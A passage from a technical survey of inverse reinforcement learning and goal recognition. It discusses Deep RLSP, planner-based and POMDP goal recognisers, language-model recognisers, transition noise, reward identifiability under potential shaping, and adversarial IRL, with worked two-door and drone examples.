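Suppose the learner currently guesses that the person likes breaking vases. The backward simulations contain an intact vase because the observed state does, but in the forward simulations the policy breaks it. The update therefore raises the estimated reward for intact vases and lowers it for broken ones.

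The reward has to be a weighted sum of features that the learner acquired beforehand. Lindner and colleagues expect that a neural network able to learn its own features from the same evidence might reward only the observed state, which would amount to hindsight relabelling.

### The missing correction for chance

The exact update contains one more term, which corrects for the other states an action could have led to. Lindner and colleagues leave it out because it takes a lot of computation and is zero in expectation. The expectation is zero when taken over all the states a person might leave behind, but not for one particular state.

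Suppose the two doors are so unreliable that either direction leads to A or B with equal probability. Arriving at B is then no evidence of what the expert wanted, and the exact update is zero. Without the correction, the learner compares a past in which the expert reached B with forward simulations that reach it half the time. It increases the reward for B in proportion to the difference of 0.5, and it keeps doing so because no policy can reduce that difference. With the ordinary doors, if the learner starts with no preference between them, the exact update is 0.08 and the update without the correction is again 0.5.

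If the doors are completely unreliable and the learner sees many final states, about half of them will show A, and the errors cancel out. A learner that sees only one state can't average out the errors this way. A robot that sees snow on a lawn could infer that the owner wanted snow, although Lindner and colleagues stress that a learner must separate what people arranged from what they couldn't control.

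### How well it works

On the small grid worlds from the 2019 work, Deep RLSP recovered the desired behaviour wherever the exact method did. Further tests in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, used states from a policy trained on the true reward. The table gives average scores when each method received one state or, for GAIL, one transition with its action. "Similar states" is a simple rule that rewards states whose features resemble those of the observed states, without considering the past.

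| Task | Policy trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Similar states | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Run forwards (cheetah) | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Run backwards (cheetah) | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hop forwards | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

Deep RLSP learned something useful on every task, but the simple rule beat it on three of the four. A state in MuJoCo includes the speed of each joint, so a single state from a running cheetah already shows that it is running, and in which direction. These three tasks therefore give little reason to simulate the past. The averages also come from only three training runs, with large differences between runs on some tasks. (The hopping scores come from a version that penalises falls. When falling ended the attempt, Deep RLSP scored only 68.)

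Inferring the past helped more with unusual skills. Deep RLSP was given one state of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, and it learned to balance and move slowly forwards, although it sometimes fell over. The simple rule produced nothing like the original skill. Jumping was harder to learn from one state, probably because a cheetah in mid-air could be doing several things. With 50 states, the result was fairly close to the original jump. The researchers judged these skills by watching videos because their attempt to measure similarity was inconclusive.

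The inverse models were hard to train and their errors accumulated, so the simulated pasts were limited to about ten steps. Deep RLSP also makes little use of where the person started. Someone leaving San Francisco airport took a different flight depending on whether they came from Tokyo or New York, but the inverse models learn from mixed data that do not preserve this information. In principle, the learner could conclude that the past looked just like the present and that the person did nothing, though this did not happen in the experiments.

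The state of a room is also limited evidence of what its occupants want. A messy room may belong to someone who likes a clean one but has been too busy to tidy it. In a shared house, the state of the kitchen reflects several people's preferences and compromises, but the model assumes that one person produced it.

### Inferring a goal from a snapshot

The methods of Shah and Lindner treat the observed state as the end of a trajectory, but a photograph may catch someone halfway. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, infer the goal from such a snapshot without knowing where the person started or how long they have been moving. For each goal, they add up the probabilities of all the paths that pass through the observed state $x$ on the way there, and divide each by the path's length $|\tau|$:

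$$p(x \mid g) = \sum_{\tau \text{ through } x} \frac{p(\tau \mid g)}{|\tau|}.$$

The division assumes that the snapshot was equally likely to come from any moment on the path. Suppose someone is standing on both a 4-step path to one gem and a 12-step path to another, and each path is equally likely to be taken by someone who wants its gem. The snapshot is then three times as likely if they want the first gem, so the probability that they want it is 75%.

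An earlier method by Lopez-Brau and colleagues simulated complete journeys and discarded those that missed the observed state. Even on a seven-by-seven grid, this took more than 300,000 simulated journeys for each goal. Chandra and colleagues instead simulate backwards and forwards from the observed state, so every path passes through it. They took the idea from computer graphics, where programs often trace light backwards from the camera because most rays leaving a lamp never reach the camera.

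The algorithm extends each path backwards, favouring previous states from which someone with the given goal would probably have moved to the current one. It stops after a random number of steps. Both choices would distort the result, so the algorithm adjusts the weight of each path to compensate. On the grid, ten samples per goal gave results comparable to those of the earlier method.

The researchers compared the algorithm's answers with the judgements of 200 people on three kinds of puzzle. In the first, an agent walks towards one of three gems. The second has keys and locked doors, like the puzzles of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues it is modelled on, so an agent standing next to a green key may want the blue gem behind a green door. In the third, a fire alarm interrupted someone spelling a word with blocks, and participants had to infer the word and which blocks the person had touched. The algorithm's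 answers correlated strongly with people's on all three.

These results extend the evidence that people reason about goals by considering what a sensible agent would do, but they don't show how people allow for bad luck. Chandra and colleagues report no transition noise in the three puzzles. Their formula, taken literally, counts only paths that eventually reach the goal. If the expert in the two-door example could not leave door B, the formula would rule out A, whereas summing over the expert's possible actions would give A a probability of 0.35.

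The timing of the snapshot also matters. A fire alarm fits the assumption that every moment was equally likely, because it interrupts people at a moment unrelated to what they are doing. A photograph taken because a drone has crashed violates that assumption, since crashes are more common where the wind is strong. The drone's position may therefore reveal more about the weather than about where the pilot was going.

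## Goal recognition with planning algorithms

Most of the methods so far need the value of every action in every state for each candidate goal, which becomes impractical in large problems. Ten lettered blocks, for example, can be arranged in stacks in nearly 59 million ways. A classical planner is a program that finds an efficient sequence of actions from a starting point to a goal, usually without examining most of the possible states. A goal recogniser can use one to work out what an expert would have done for each goal. But classical planners assume that each action has only one possible result, so a recogniser that relies on one can treat an accidental outcome as if the expert had intended it.

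### Comparing the cheapest plans

Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, kept a goal as a candidate if at least one optimal plan for it contained the observed actions in order. This rule is too strict for experts who make mistakes. In one of their later examples, an agent takes a slightly roundabout path across an 11-by-11 grid to one of six goals. No optimal plan for any goal fits that path, so the rule rejects all six, including the one the agent reached.

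A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the rule with a probability. For each goal $G$, the recogniser finds the cost $c(G,O)$ of the cheapest plan that fits the observations $O$, and the cost $c(G,\bar{O})$ of the cheapest plan that doesn't. It then converts the difference to a likelihood:

$$\Delta(G,O) = c(G,O) - c(G,\bar{O}), \qquad P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta\,\Delta(G,O)}}.$$

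The scale $\beta$ plays the part of the inverse temperature in softmax choice. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior for each goal.

An ordinary planner can compute both costs. The recogniser adds an artificial fact to the problem, which becomes true once a plan has performed all the observed actions in order. For each candidate goal, it then runs the planner twice, once requiring this fact to be true and once requiring it to be false. Twenty candidate goals therefore require solving 40 planning problems.

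In the grid example, after six steps, the lowest-cost path to goal A that fits the observations has a cost of about 11.2, compared with about 8.1 for the lowest-cost path that doesn't fit them. For goal C the difference is only 0.8. With a scale of 1, the observations have a probability of 0.04 if the agent's goal is A and 0.30 if it is C.

The comparison with plans that don't fit can separate goals that the 2009 rule could not. Suppose an agent can move only horizontally or vertically, and its first move is up. One possible goal is directly above it, and two others are above it to the left and right. A shortest path to any of the three can start with a move up. But any other first move would add two steps to the path to the goal directly above, while an agent heading for one of the other goals could move sideways toward it first without adding any. With equal priors and a scale of 1, the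 goal directly above gets a probability of 0.47 and the other two get 0.27 each.

However, the formula considers only the best plan of each kind. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one fits the observations, an agent that chose among them at random would produce those observations 25% of the time, but the formula gives 50%.

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of problem, with between 10% and 100% of the actions visible. In one, an agent stacked blocks to spell one of 20 words. With a planner that guarantees an optimal plan, the true word always ranked first or tied for first, but when only 10% of the actions were visible, an average of six words tied. Each problem took between 20 and 35 minutes.

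A faster planner that stopped at the first plan it found took less than a minute. But it never put the true word among the top-ranked words when 10% of the actions were visible, and did so only 73% of the time when all the actions were visible. A recogniser can therefore infer the wrong goal for an expert who makes no mistakes, because a planner that overestimates the cost of fitting the observations makes a sensible action look inefficient.

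### Landmarks

Landmarks are the facts that every plan for a goal must make true at some point. For example, anyone who delivers a parcel by lorry must at some point have the parcel in the lorry. Some recognisers instead use the actions that every plan must include. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, describe a recogniser of this kind by Pereira and colleagues. It gives each goal the score

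$$\text{score}(G,O) = \frac{\text{number of landmarks of } G \text{ observed so far}}{\text{total number of landmarks of } G}$$

and returns the goal with the highest score, or several if they tie.

Finding every landmark can be as hard as planning, but a fast approximation finds many of them. The recogniser needs to run this approximation only once per problem. The recogniser took a few seconds on the problems that Gusmão and colleagues used.

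The score does not depend on what the agent does between landmarks. An agent that walks straight to the lorry gets the same score as one that first wanders around the warehouse, although the second may be looking for something else.

### A slip that looks like a decision

Recognisers often have a record of positions instead of actions, and some apply the 2010 formula to the positions. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) does this for one of the methods it tests. Suppose a drone can fly one square north, south, east or west at a time. Destination A is four squares east, and destination B is two squares east and two north. The pilot wants to reach A and commands "east", but a gust blows the drone one square north.

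That square is out of the way for A but on one of the shortest paths to B. The planner, which knows nothing about gusts, finds these costs:

| Goal | Cheapest path through the observed square | Cheapest path that avoids it | Likelihood with a scale of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 0.12 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |

With equal priors, the probability of B is 0.50 / 0.62, or about 0.81. This calculation treats the slip as a decision to go north. Lowering the scale to 0.5 would reduce the probability to 0.65, but it would weaken the evidence from deliberate detours just as much.

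A recogniser that models the wind can make better inferences from the same record. Suppose the two likelihoods in the table are the probabilities that the pilot would choose to go north, and that a gust blows the drone north 30% of the time, whatever the pilot commands. The drone then goes north with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.38 if the pilot wants A, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.65 if the pilot wants B. The posterior for B falls to 0.63. If gusts blow the drone north 60% of the time, it falls to 0.55, but the plan-cost method still gives 0.81.

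If the drone next flies back to where it started, that should be evidence for A, because a pilot who wanted A would have had a good reason to return, while one who wanted B would have wasted two steps. But the planner treats the return as a pointless loop under either goal. The cost of fitting the observations rises to 6 for both, so the odds are only even. The drone then has to fly three squares east before the method favours A.

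Recording the pilot's commands doesn't solve the problem if the planner cannot represent a failed command. The first "east" gives goal A a probability of 0.64. When the pilot then commands "south" from the square where the gust left the drone, the planner still treats "east" as having worked. To explain the second command, it must add a loop back to that square. This penalizes both goals equally, and the odds return to even. The pilot's correction cancels the evidence from the first command instead of adding to it.

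Landmarks can fail in a similar way. In the two-door example, every plan for door B must bring the expert to door B. When the expert goes left and ends up there, B scores 1 and A scores 0. Using actions as landmarks would avoid this error, but the recogniser would have nothing to count, because either direction can lead to either door and so neither is necessary.

### Recognisers that allow for chance

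The recogniser can avoid these errors by averaging costs over the possible outcomes of each action, as Bayesian inverse planning does in a Markov decision process. *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2011) extended this to experts who cannot see the whole state. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes such an expert by a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state and changes with what the expert sees. The expert chooses actions by softmax, based on the expected cost of reaching its goal from its current belief.

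They illustrate this with an agent searching three drawers for item A, item B or both. Item A is in drawer 1 with probability 0.6 and in drawer 2 with probability 0.4. Item B is in drawers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The agent has a 20% chance of overlooking an item in front of it. The recogniser observes the agent opening drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again.

The recogniser assigns probability 0.53 to the agent wanting only A, 0.31 to only B and 0.16 to both, compared with prior probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Returning to drawer 1 makes sense for someone who may have overlooked item A there. Under the assumption that every search succeeds, the third action would have no good explanation.

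When some actions are missing from the record, the recogniser simulates many complete attempts at each goal and counts the fraction that contain the observed actions in order. Bad luck is as common in these simulations as in the environment, so the recogniser doesn't have to attribute it to the expert's choices. However, this method works poorly for rare sequences. If one in 10,000 attempts at the true goal contains the observed actions, a recogniser that runs 1,000 simulations has a 90% chance of finding none and wrongly ruling the goal out.

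In one of their test problems, an agent wants coffee, a printed article or both, and the printer jams with probability 0.2. The problems had between 2,304 and 69,120 states, and the planner took between three and ten seconds to find the starting values for all the goals. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that POMDP planners handle large problems much less well than classical planners do.

A recogniser can also learn the values or policies from practice, so nobody has to write down the transition probabilities. *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) provides a shared benchmark for several such methods. GRAQL, for example, uses reinforcement learning to estimate action values for each goal, but works only with discrete states and actions. DRACO also handles continuous movements.

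Slips occur during practice, so the learned values can average over them. This works only if the practice environment is as noisy as the expert's and the training doesn't bias the values, as hindsight relabelling can.

GRAML, another method in the benchmark, treats goal recognition as learning to measure how similar sequences are. If those sequences include positions, a slip towards B could make an expert's trajectory look more like the examples for B.

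### Designing environments that reveal goals

When the observer can change the environment, goal recognition design looks for changes that reveal the agent's goal sooner. For example, if the routes to two destinations share their first ten squares, a barrier might make them diverge after two. A common measure is worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an optimal agent can take towards its goal before an observer can tell which goal it is. Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, point out that a recogniser should treat several goals as plausible until then.

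Wayllace and colleagues extended goal recognition design to actions with random outcomes, where the number of steps before the goal becomes clear is also random. Suppose each command moves the drone forward only half the time and otherwise leaves it where it is. Crossing ten shared squares then takes 20 steps on average, and the barrier reduces this to four.

Reducing the noise can help as much as separating the routes. In the two-door example, an observer who sees only that the expert arrived at door B gives B a probability of 0.65. If the designer reduced the chance of slipping from 0.3 to 0.1, the same arrival would give B a probability of 0.89. The expert would reach the chosen door more often and, under softmax choice, would also choose more carefully. A barrier that separates the routes earlier could still make the drone's position less informative if it sends both routes through a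 windier area.

### Moving to get a better view

An observer that can't change the environment may still be able to choose where to look. Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues give the example of placing a single monitor to tell which of two goals an agent has. The monitor is more useful on a square that lies on the best route to only one goal, because the agent will probably pass a square shared by both routes whichever goal it has. Seeing nobody at the monitored square is then evidence for the other goal.

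Their recogniser maintains a joint probability distribution over the agent's position and goal, and updates it after every observation, including those that detect nothing. The update sums over the agent's possible actions and the states each could lead to, so it can account for actions that don't have their intended effect. In the tests, however, every move succeeded. The agents sometimes took odd routes because they had their own costs for different squares, which the observer didn't know.

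The tests used grids of 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 squares, with three possible goals and 50 tasks in each of six settings. An observer that used the joint probability and always moved towards the agent's most likely position ended with more than half the probability on the true goal in 60% to 82% of tasks. An observer that searched for the agent and followed it, but learned nothing from empty squares, did so in 16% to 66%. Planning several moves ahead gave the best result, 86%, when the agent started nearby on the larger grid, but only 30% when it started furthest away.

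### Goals made of smaller tasks

*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner that divides tasks into smaller ones. For example, cooking dinner involves making several dishes, each of which involves many actions. In the model, the agent chooses how to divide the task and then how to order the resulting actions, and the recogniser observes some or all of the actions completed so far. The likelihood is based on comparing the best plan that fits the observations with the best plan overall, whereas the 2010 method compares the best plan that fits with the best one that doesn't.

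An earlier recogniser by Höller and colleagues rejects a goal if even one observed action isn't part of a plan for it. For example, if someone making soup picks up a plate, the recogniser rules out soup as the goal. The new model can treat picking up the plate as an extra action that makes soup less likely without ruling it out. This requires a planner that can insert extra actions, and few planners can do this.

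In a kitchen test with more than 1,000 possible menus, the new recogniser did better than the earlier one early in the plan but worse later. At the 40% mark, with all the actions so far visible, its first choice was correct in 44.0% of cases, compared with 32.6% for the earlier recogniser. At the 80% mark, the figures were 80.3% and 91.5%. By then, the true menu was among the new recogniser's top three choices 96.3% of the time, so its main difficulty was ranking the last few candidates. The actions in the model always had their intended effects.

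### Several routes to the same goal

Most benchmarks contain plans from similar planning programs, so a recogniser may do well because the test plans resemble the ones its own planner would choose. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) instead generate five different plans for each goal. Their Version Coverage Score is the fraction of these plans from which a recogniser identifies the goal.

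They tested the landmark recogniser with different requirements for this score. With 10% of the actions visible, its precision (the proportion of returned goals that were correct) was 57% if it had to succeed on at least one of five plans, and 13% if it had to succeed on all five. With every action visible, the figures were 95% and 93%.

Abdelwahed and colleagues take the decline as evidence that the recogniser depends on familiar plans. But requiring five successes would lower the result even without that dependence. A recogniser with an independent 60% chance of success on each plan would succeed on all five only 8% of the time. They also report accuracy, which counts correctly rejected wrong goals as well. With 10% of the actions visible, it was 85% on the old benchmark. On the new one, it was 82% when the recogniser had to succeed on at least half the plans and 76% when it had to succeed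 on all of them. The evidence for planner bias is therefore weaker than the fall in precision suggests.

### Asking a language model

Gusmão and colleagues gave language models a description of the possible actions, the starting situation, the candidate goals and some of the agent's actions, without examples or extra training. The table shows how often each recogniser's top-ranked goals included the true one, across four kinds of planning problem.

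| Recogniser | 10% of actions visible | 50% visible | 100% visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 24.5% |

When few actions are visible, GPT-OSS-20B appears to beat the landmark recogniser partly because it returned more goals, an average of 4.9 compared with 1.3. Its precision was lower, at 27.6% compared with 39.4%. GPT-4o's results hardly improved when it was given more actions, which suggests that it relied on what usually happens in such problems. Qwen often returned no answer.

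Language models can probably do better than these results show. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time of the tests, but newer models have since replaced it. The prompt also required scores before the explanation, and Gusmão and colleagues suggest that reversing the order might help. They removed actions from the records but never substituted wrong ones, and every action had only one possible outcome.

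### Learning how people move

Anschel and Keren's recogniser learns from recorded trajectories how agents usually move towards a goal, so it doesn't need a planner or a description of the environment. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a realistic example in many small steps. For each candidate goal, the network generates trajectories towards it, and the recogniser steers them to fit the observations. The recogniser then uses Bayes' rule to compare the goals by how well their trajectories fit.

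Anschel and Keren compared it with five other methods, including a neural network that classifies partial trajectories directly. The table compares these two methods on recordings of cars at roundabouts and pedestrians at intersections, at locations that were not in the training data. "Confidently wrong" means that the recogniser gave a wrong goal a probability of at least 0.92.

| Measure | Diffusion, cars | Classifier, cars | Diffusion, pedestrians | Classifier, pedestrians |
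|---|---|---|---|---|
| True goal ranked first | 71.3% | 63.4% | 65.7% | 57.1% |
| Confidently wrong | 14.1% | 48.4% | 17.0% | 51.2% |

Cars on a roundabout follow much the same curve until they exit, so their paths give a recogniser little basis for a confident prediction before then. On an easier simulated problem where the routes separated early, the classifier ranked the true goal first more often (88.4% compared with 84.6%), but it was also confidently wrong about five times as often.

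Learning from trajectories could account for slips if the labels record what people wanted. If each label is instead the place the person reached, as in hindsight relabelling, the training data will contain no failures. For example, when a driver misses an exit at a roundabout and takes the next one, the data may list that next exit as the goal.

### Which tests include chance

Missing actions, inaccurate sensors and failed actions all make goals harder to recognise. Every test in the table leaves out some observations, but only the POMDP tests clearly include transition noise.

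| Test | Missing observations | Noisy observations | Transition noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramírez and Geffner, classical planners | Yes | No | No |
| Ramírez and Geffner, POMDPs | Yes | No | Yes, such as a printer that jams |
| Zhang and colleagues, active observer | Yes | No | No |
| Shamir and colleagues | Yes | Random changes to states and actions | Not tested separately |
| Zhang and colleagues, hierarchical tasks | Yes | No | No |
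| Abdelwahed and colleagues | Yes | The plan generator can add them | No |
| Anschel and Keren | The rest of the path | Yes | Not tested separately |
| Gusmão and colleagues | Yes | No | No |

Adding random errors to a finished recording does not simulate transition noise. When a gust blows a drone one square too far north, the pilot has to respond, and that response is evidence about the goal. If a camera only records the drone in the wrong square, the pilot carries on as before, and the next accurate reading shows the drone on its route. A test of whether recognisers can use the evidence from such responses would need to make some actions fail while the expert is acting, and let the expert see the result.

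## What demonstrations cannot reveal about a reward

A goal recogniser considers only the candidate goals on its list, but a learner that infers a whole reward function has no such list. In the two-door example, an expert who keeps going left may want door A or may simply like going left. The learner knows the transition probabilities and how reliably the expert chooses, but even unlimited demonstrations at those two doors cannot show which explanation is right. The reward is therefore not identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of this kind do not determine it uniquely.

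### Rewards that predict the same behaviour

The first explanation, the door reward, gives 1 for reaching A and 0 for anything else. The other, the direction reward, gives 0.7 for going left and 0.3 for going right, whichever door the expert reaches. Under both, the expected reward is 0.7 for going left and 0.3 for going right, so an expert with an inverse temperature of 5 goes left 88% of the time in either case.

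Now suppose someone swaps the doors, so that going left leads to A only 30% of the time. An expert with the door reward who knows about the swap will go right 88% of the time and reach A in 65% of attempts. A robot that has learned the direction reward will still go left 88% of the time and reach A in only 35%.

The two rewards are related by potential shaping. Take any function $\Phi(s)$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, which says how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. The shaped reward is

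$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

At each step, shaping adds the discounted potential of the next state, averaged over where the action might lead, and subtracts that state's potential on the following step. On average these terms cancel, except for the starting state's potential, which is subtracted whatever the expert does. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$. Softmax choice depends only on differences between action values, so the policy doesn't change.

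The door reward becomes the direction reward if door A has a potential of 1, every other potential is 0, and there is no discounting. Going left then has an expected immediate reward of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and going right has 0.3. At door A, subtracting the potential of 1 from the reward of 1 leaves 0. The direction reward now includes the transition probabilities, which is why it favors the wrong direction when those probabilities change.

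Potential shaping is also the only ambiguity of this kind. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, presents a theorem that goes back to 2002 work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar. It concerns soft-optimal experts, whose choices satisfy the soft Bellman equations. If the transition probabilities and discount factor are known, two rewards lead such an expert to the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping. With 100 states and five actions, the reward consists of 500 numbers. The policy supplies only 400, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so one number per state remains undetermined.

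One reward in this family requires no inference about the expert's goals. It assigns each action the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it, $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, and the policy it predicts matches the expert's perfectly. This reward amounts to "do what the expert did", and it exists for any expert who takes every action with nonzero probability. A perfect fit to behaviour is therefore no evidence that a learner has found what the expert wanted.

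A reward inferred from demonstrations is often good enough despite this ambiguity. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that every reward in the family gives the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. A robot that will only face the original doors can therefore use the direction reward safely. The ambiguity matters when predicting behaviour under new dynamics or reading the reward as a description of the expert's preferences.

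The demonstrations also don't reveal why the expert's choices are noisy. Economists use almost the same model as IRL researchers, but they assume that each option has a private, randomly varying benefit and that the expert always takes the best action once this benefit is included. Kang proves that, for a suitable distribution of these benefits, the two models give identical predictions. An expert who wants A and goes right 12% of the time may be making mistakes, or may on those occasions have a good reason that nobody else can see.

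### Fixing the missing numbers by assumption

Economists usually resolve the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward for one action, called the anchor action, in every state. In a well-known model of when to replace a bus engine, replacement is the anchor because the cost of a new engine is known. Ratios of choice probabilities show how much better or worse every other action is than the anchor, and a linear equation then gives the value of each state. These differences and state values together determine the whole reward.

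The inferred reward depends heavily on the anchors. In the two-door example, the learner needs to know the reward for going right and the reward for being at each door, where no choices remain. If it sets all of these to zero, it will infer a reward of 0.4 for going left. This predicts the expert's behaviour perfectly, but it is wrong and will fail when the doors are swapped. If the learner instead correctly sets the reward for being at A to 1, it will infer that going left is worth nothing in itself, but only because someone has already told it what the expert wanted.

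*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* allows other assumptions, such as a known average reward over the actions in each state. In medicine, for example, that average could come from historical records of how patients fared under standard care. This is more credible than a value of zero chosen for convenience, because the records contain information about outcomes that the demonstrations lack.

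### When the reward depends only on the state

Another way to narrow the possibilities is to assume that the expert cares about where they are, not about which actions they take. This excludes the direction reward from the start. Some ambiguity can remain, because shaping one state-only reward may produce another. For that to happen, the shaping term has to be the same for every action in a given state. The learner can therefore identify a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when the transition probabilities satisfy this condition: if

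$$\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')$$

is the same for every action $a$ in each state $s$, then $\Phi$ must be constant. In other words, the expert's actions must be varied enough in their effects that no uneven potential could go unnoticed.

At the two doors, the sum is $0.7\,\Phi(A) + 0.3\,\Phi(B)$ for going left and $0.3\,\Phi(A) + 0.7\,\Phi(B)$ for going right. These are equal only if the doors have the same potential, so the learner can work out how much more the expert values A than B. (The reward for standing at the starting point stays unknown, because the expert collects it whatever they do.)

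Suppose there is also a door C, which the expert reaches 10% of the time whichever way they go. Its potential adds the same amount to both sums, so the expert would make the same choices whatever that potential was. More generally, a single decision between two actions gives the learner only one comparison, however many places the actions might lead. The learner has to get the other comparisons from decisions made elsewhere.

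Transition noise makes a reward estimate more sensitive to error, even when the reward is still identifiable. If the slip probability is $e$, the learner recovers the difference in reward between the doors by dividing the log-odds of going left by $5(1-2e)$. An error of 0.2 in the estimated log-odds becomes an error of 0.1 in the reward difference at a slip probability of 0.3, and 0.4 at a slip probability of 0.45. At 0.5 the divisor is zero, so the learner can't recover the difference.

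### Demonstrations in several environments

The learner does not need to assume a state-only reward if it observes the same expert under different dynamics. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant if the expert is soft-optimal and has the same reward in both.

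In the two-door example, let $\ell$ be how much more the expert likes going left than right, and $d$ how much more they like door A than door B. With the doors in their original positions, the expert's choices imply that $\ell + 0.4d = 0.4$. The door reward ($\ell = 0$, $d = 1$) and the direction reward ($\ell = 0.4$, $d = 0$) both satisfy this equation, as do infinitely many mixtures of them. With the doors swapped, the choices of an expert who wants A imply that $\ell - 0.4d = -0.4$, and only $\ell = 0$ and $d = 1$ satisfy both equations.

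The amount of data the learner needs depends on how much the second environment differs from the first. The table compares the two rewards when the expert wants A and has an inverse temperature of 5. The last column gives the number of attempts in the second environment needed for the expected log-odds on the door reward to reach the equivalent of 99 to 1.

| Second environment | Chance of going left, door reward | Chance of going left, direction reward | Attempts needed |
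|---|---|---|---|
| Original doors again | 0.88 | 0.88 | No number is enough |
| Slip probability of 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.88 | About 450 |
| Slip probability of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.88 | About 11 |
| Doors swapped | 0.12 | 0.88 | About 3 |

The slightly more reliable doors identify the reward in theory, but would be nearly useless in practice. The completely random doors work much better. When direction doesn't affect which door the expert reaches, an expert who cares only about doors has no reason to prefer left, so any preference they show must be for the direction itself. The random doors can therefore show whether the expert cares about doors at all, even though they can't show which door the expert wants.

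Changing the discount factor can also separate the explanations. Suppose the learner watches a second expert who has the same preferences but values a reward half as much if it comes one step later. This expert will go left 88% of the time if they like going left, but only 73% if they want door A, because the pleasure of going left is immediate and door A comes a step later. Cao and colleagues show that two distinct discount factors can determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to two or three experts whose environments differ in dynamics, discount factor or both.

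*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses potential shaping to restate Cao and colleagues' requirement that the environments be "sufficiently different". Suppose one potential shapes the reward in the first environment and another shapes it in the second. If some non-trivial pair of potentials produces the same shaped reward in both, the demonstrations fit both that reward and the original, and the learner can't tell which is correct. For example, if both directions lead to door C 10% of the time in both environments, the second environment reveals no more about C than the first.

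### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Collecting demonstrations in several environments takes a lot of work, so it would be useful to learn a transferable reward from demonstrations in just one. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) attempt this in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by training two neural networks and a policy together. Like GAIL, their method trains a discriminator to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, but they design the discriminator so that they can extract a reward from it after training.

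For a transition from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that it came from the expert is

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Here $\pi$ is the learner's current policy and $f$ is a score for how much the transition resembles the expert's behaviour. One network supplies $g$, which is meant to become the reward. The other supplies $h$, a potential that is meant to absorb everything that shaping could explain. Training repeats three steps:

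1. Run the current policy and record its transitions.
2. Adjust $g$ and $h$ so that the discriminator better separates these transitions from the expert's.
3. Improve the policy, using $\log D - \log(1-D)$ as its reward. This equals $f(s,a,s') - \log \pi(a \mid s)$, so the policy seeks a high score while keeping its choices varied.

If the policy comes to match the expert's, the discriminator can do no better than to give every transition a probability of one half. The score must then equal $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. For a soft-optimal expert with an inverse temperature of 1, this logarithm is the value of the action minus the value of the state. When each action has one certain result and the reward depends only on the state, that difference is

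$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

which has the same form as $f$. Setting $g$ to the true reward and $h$ to the true value $V$ therefore gives a perfect fit.

The learner still needs to know that no other split fits as well. Suppose that $g$ is off by $\delta(s)$ and $h$ by $\Delta(s)$. For the score to stay correct, these errors have to cancel on every possible transition:

$$\delta(s) - \Delta(s) + \gamma\,\Delta(s') = 0.$$

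If the expert could have gone from $s$ to either of two next states, $\Delta$ must be equal at both, since nothing else in the equation changes. If chains of such pairs connect all the states, $\Delta$ is the same everywhere, and so is $\delta$. The learner has then recovered the reward up to a constant. Fu and colleagues call this requirement on the environment "decomposability."

Suppose a drone flies over a chessboard and every command moves it one square up, down, left or right. Each move takes it to a square of the other colour, so no square leads to both colours in one move. A learner could add a bonus to every white square without changing its predictions of the pilot's behaviour, because the drone alternates between the colours whatever the pilot does. Letting the drone hover fixes this, and Fu and colleagues suggest adding such self-transitions.

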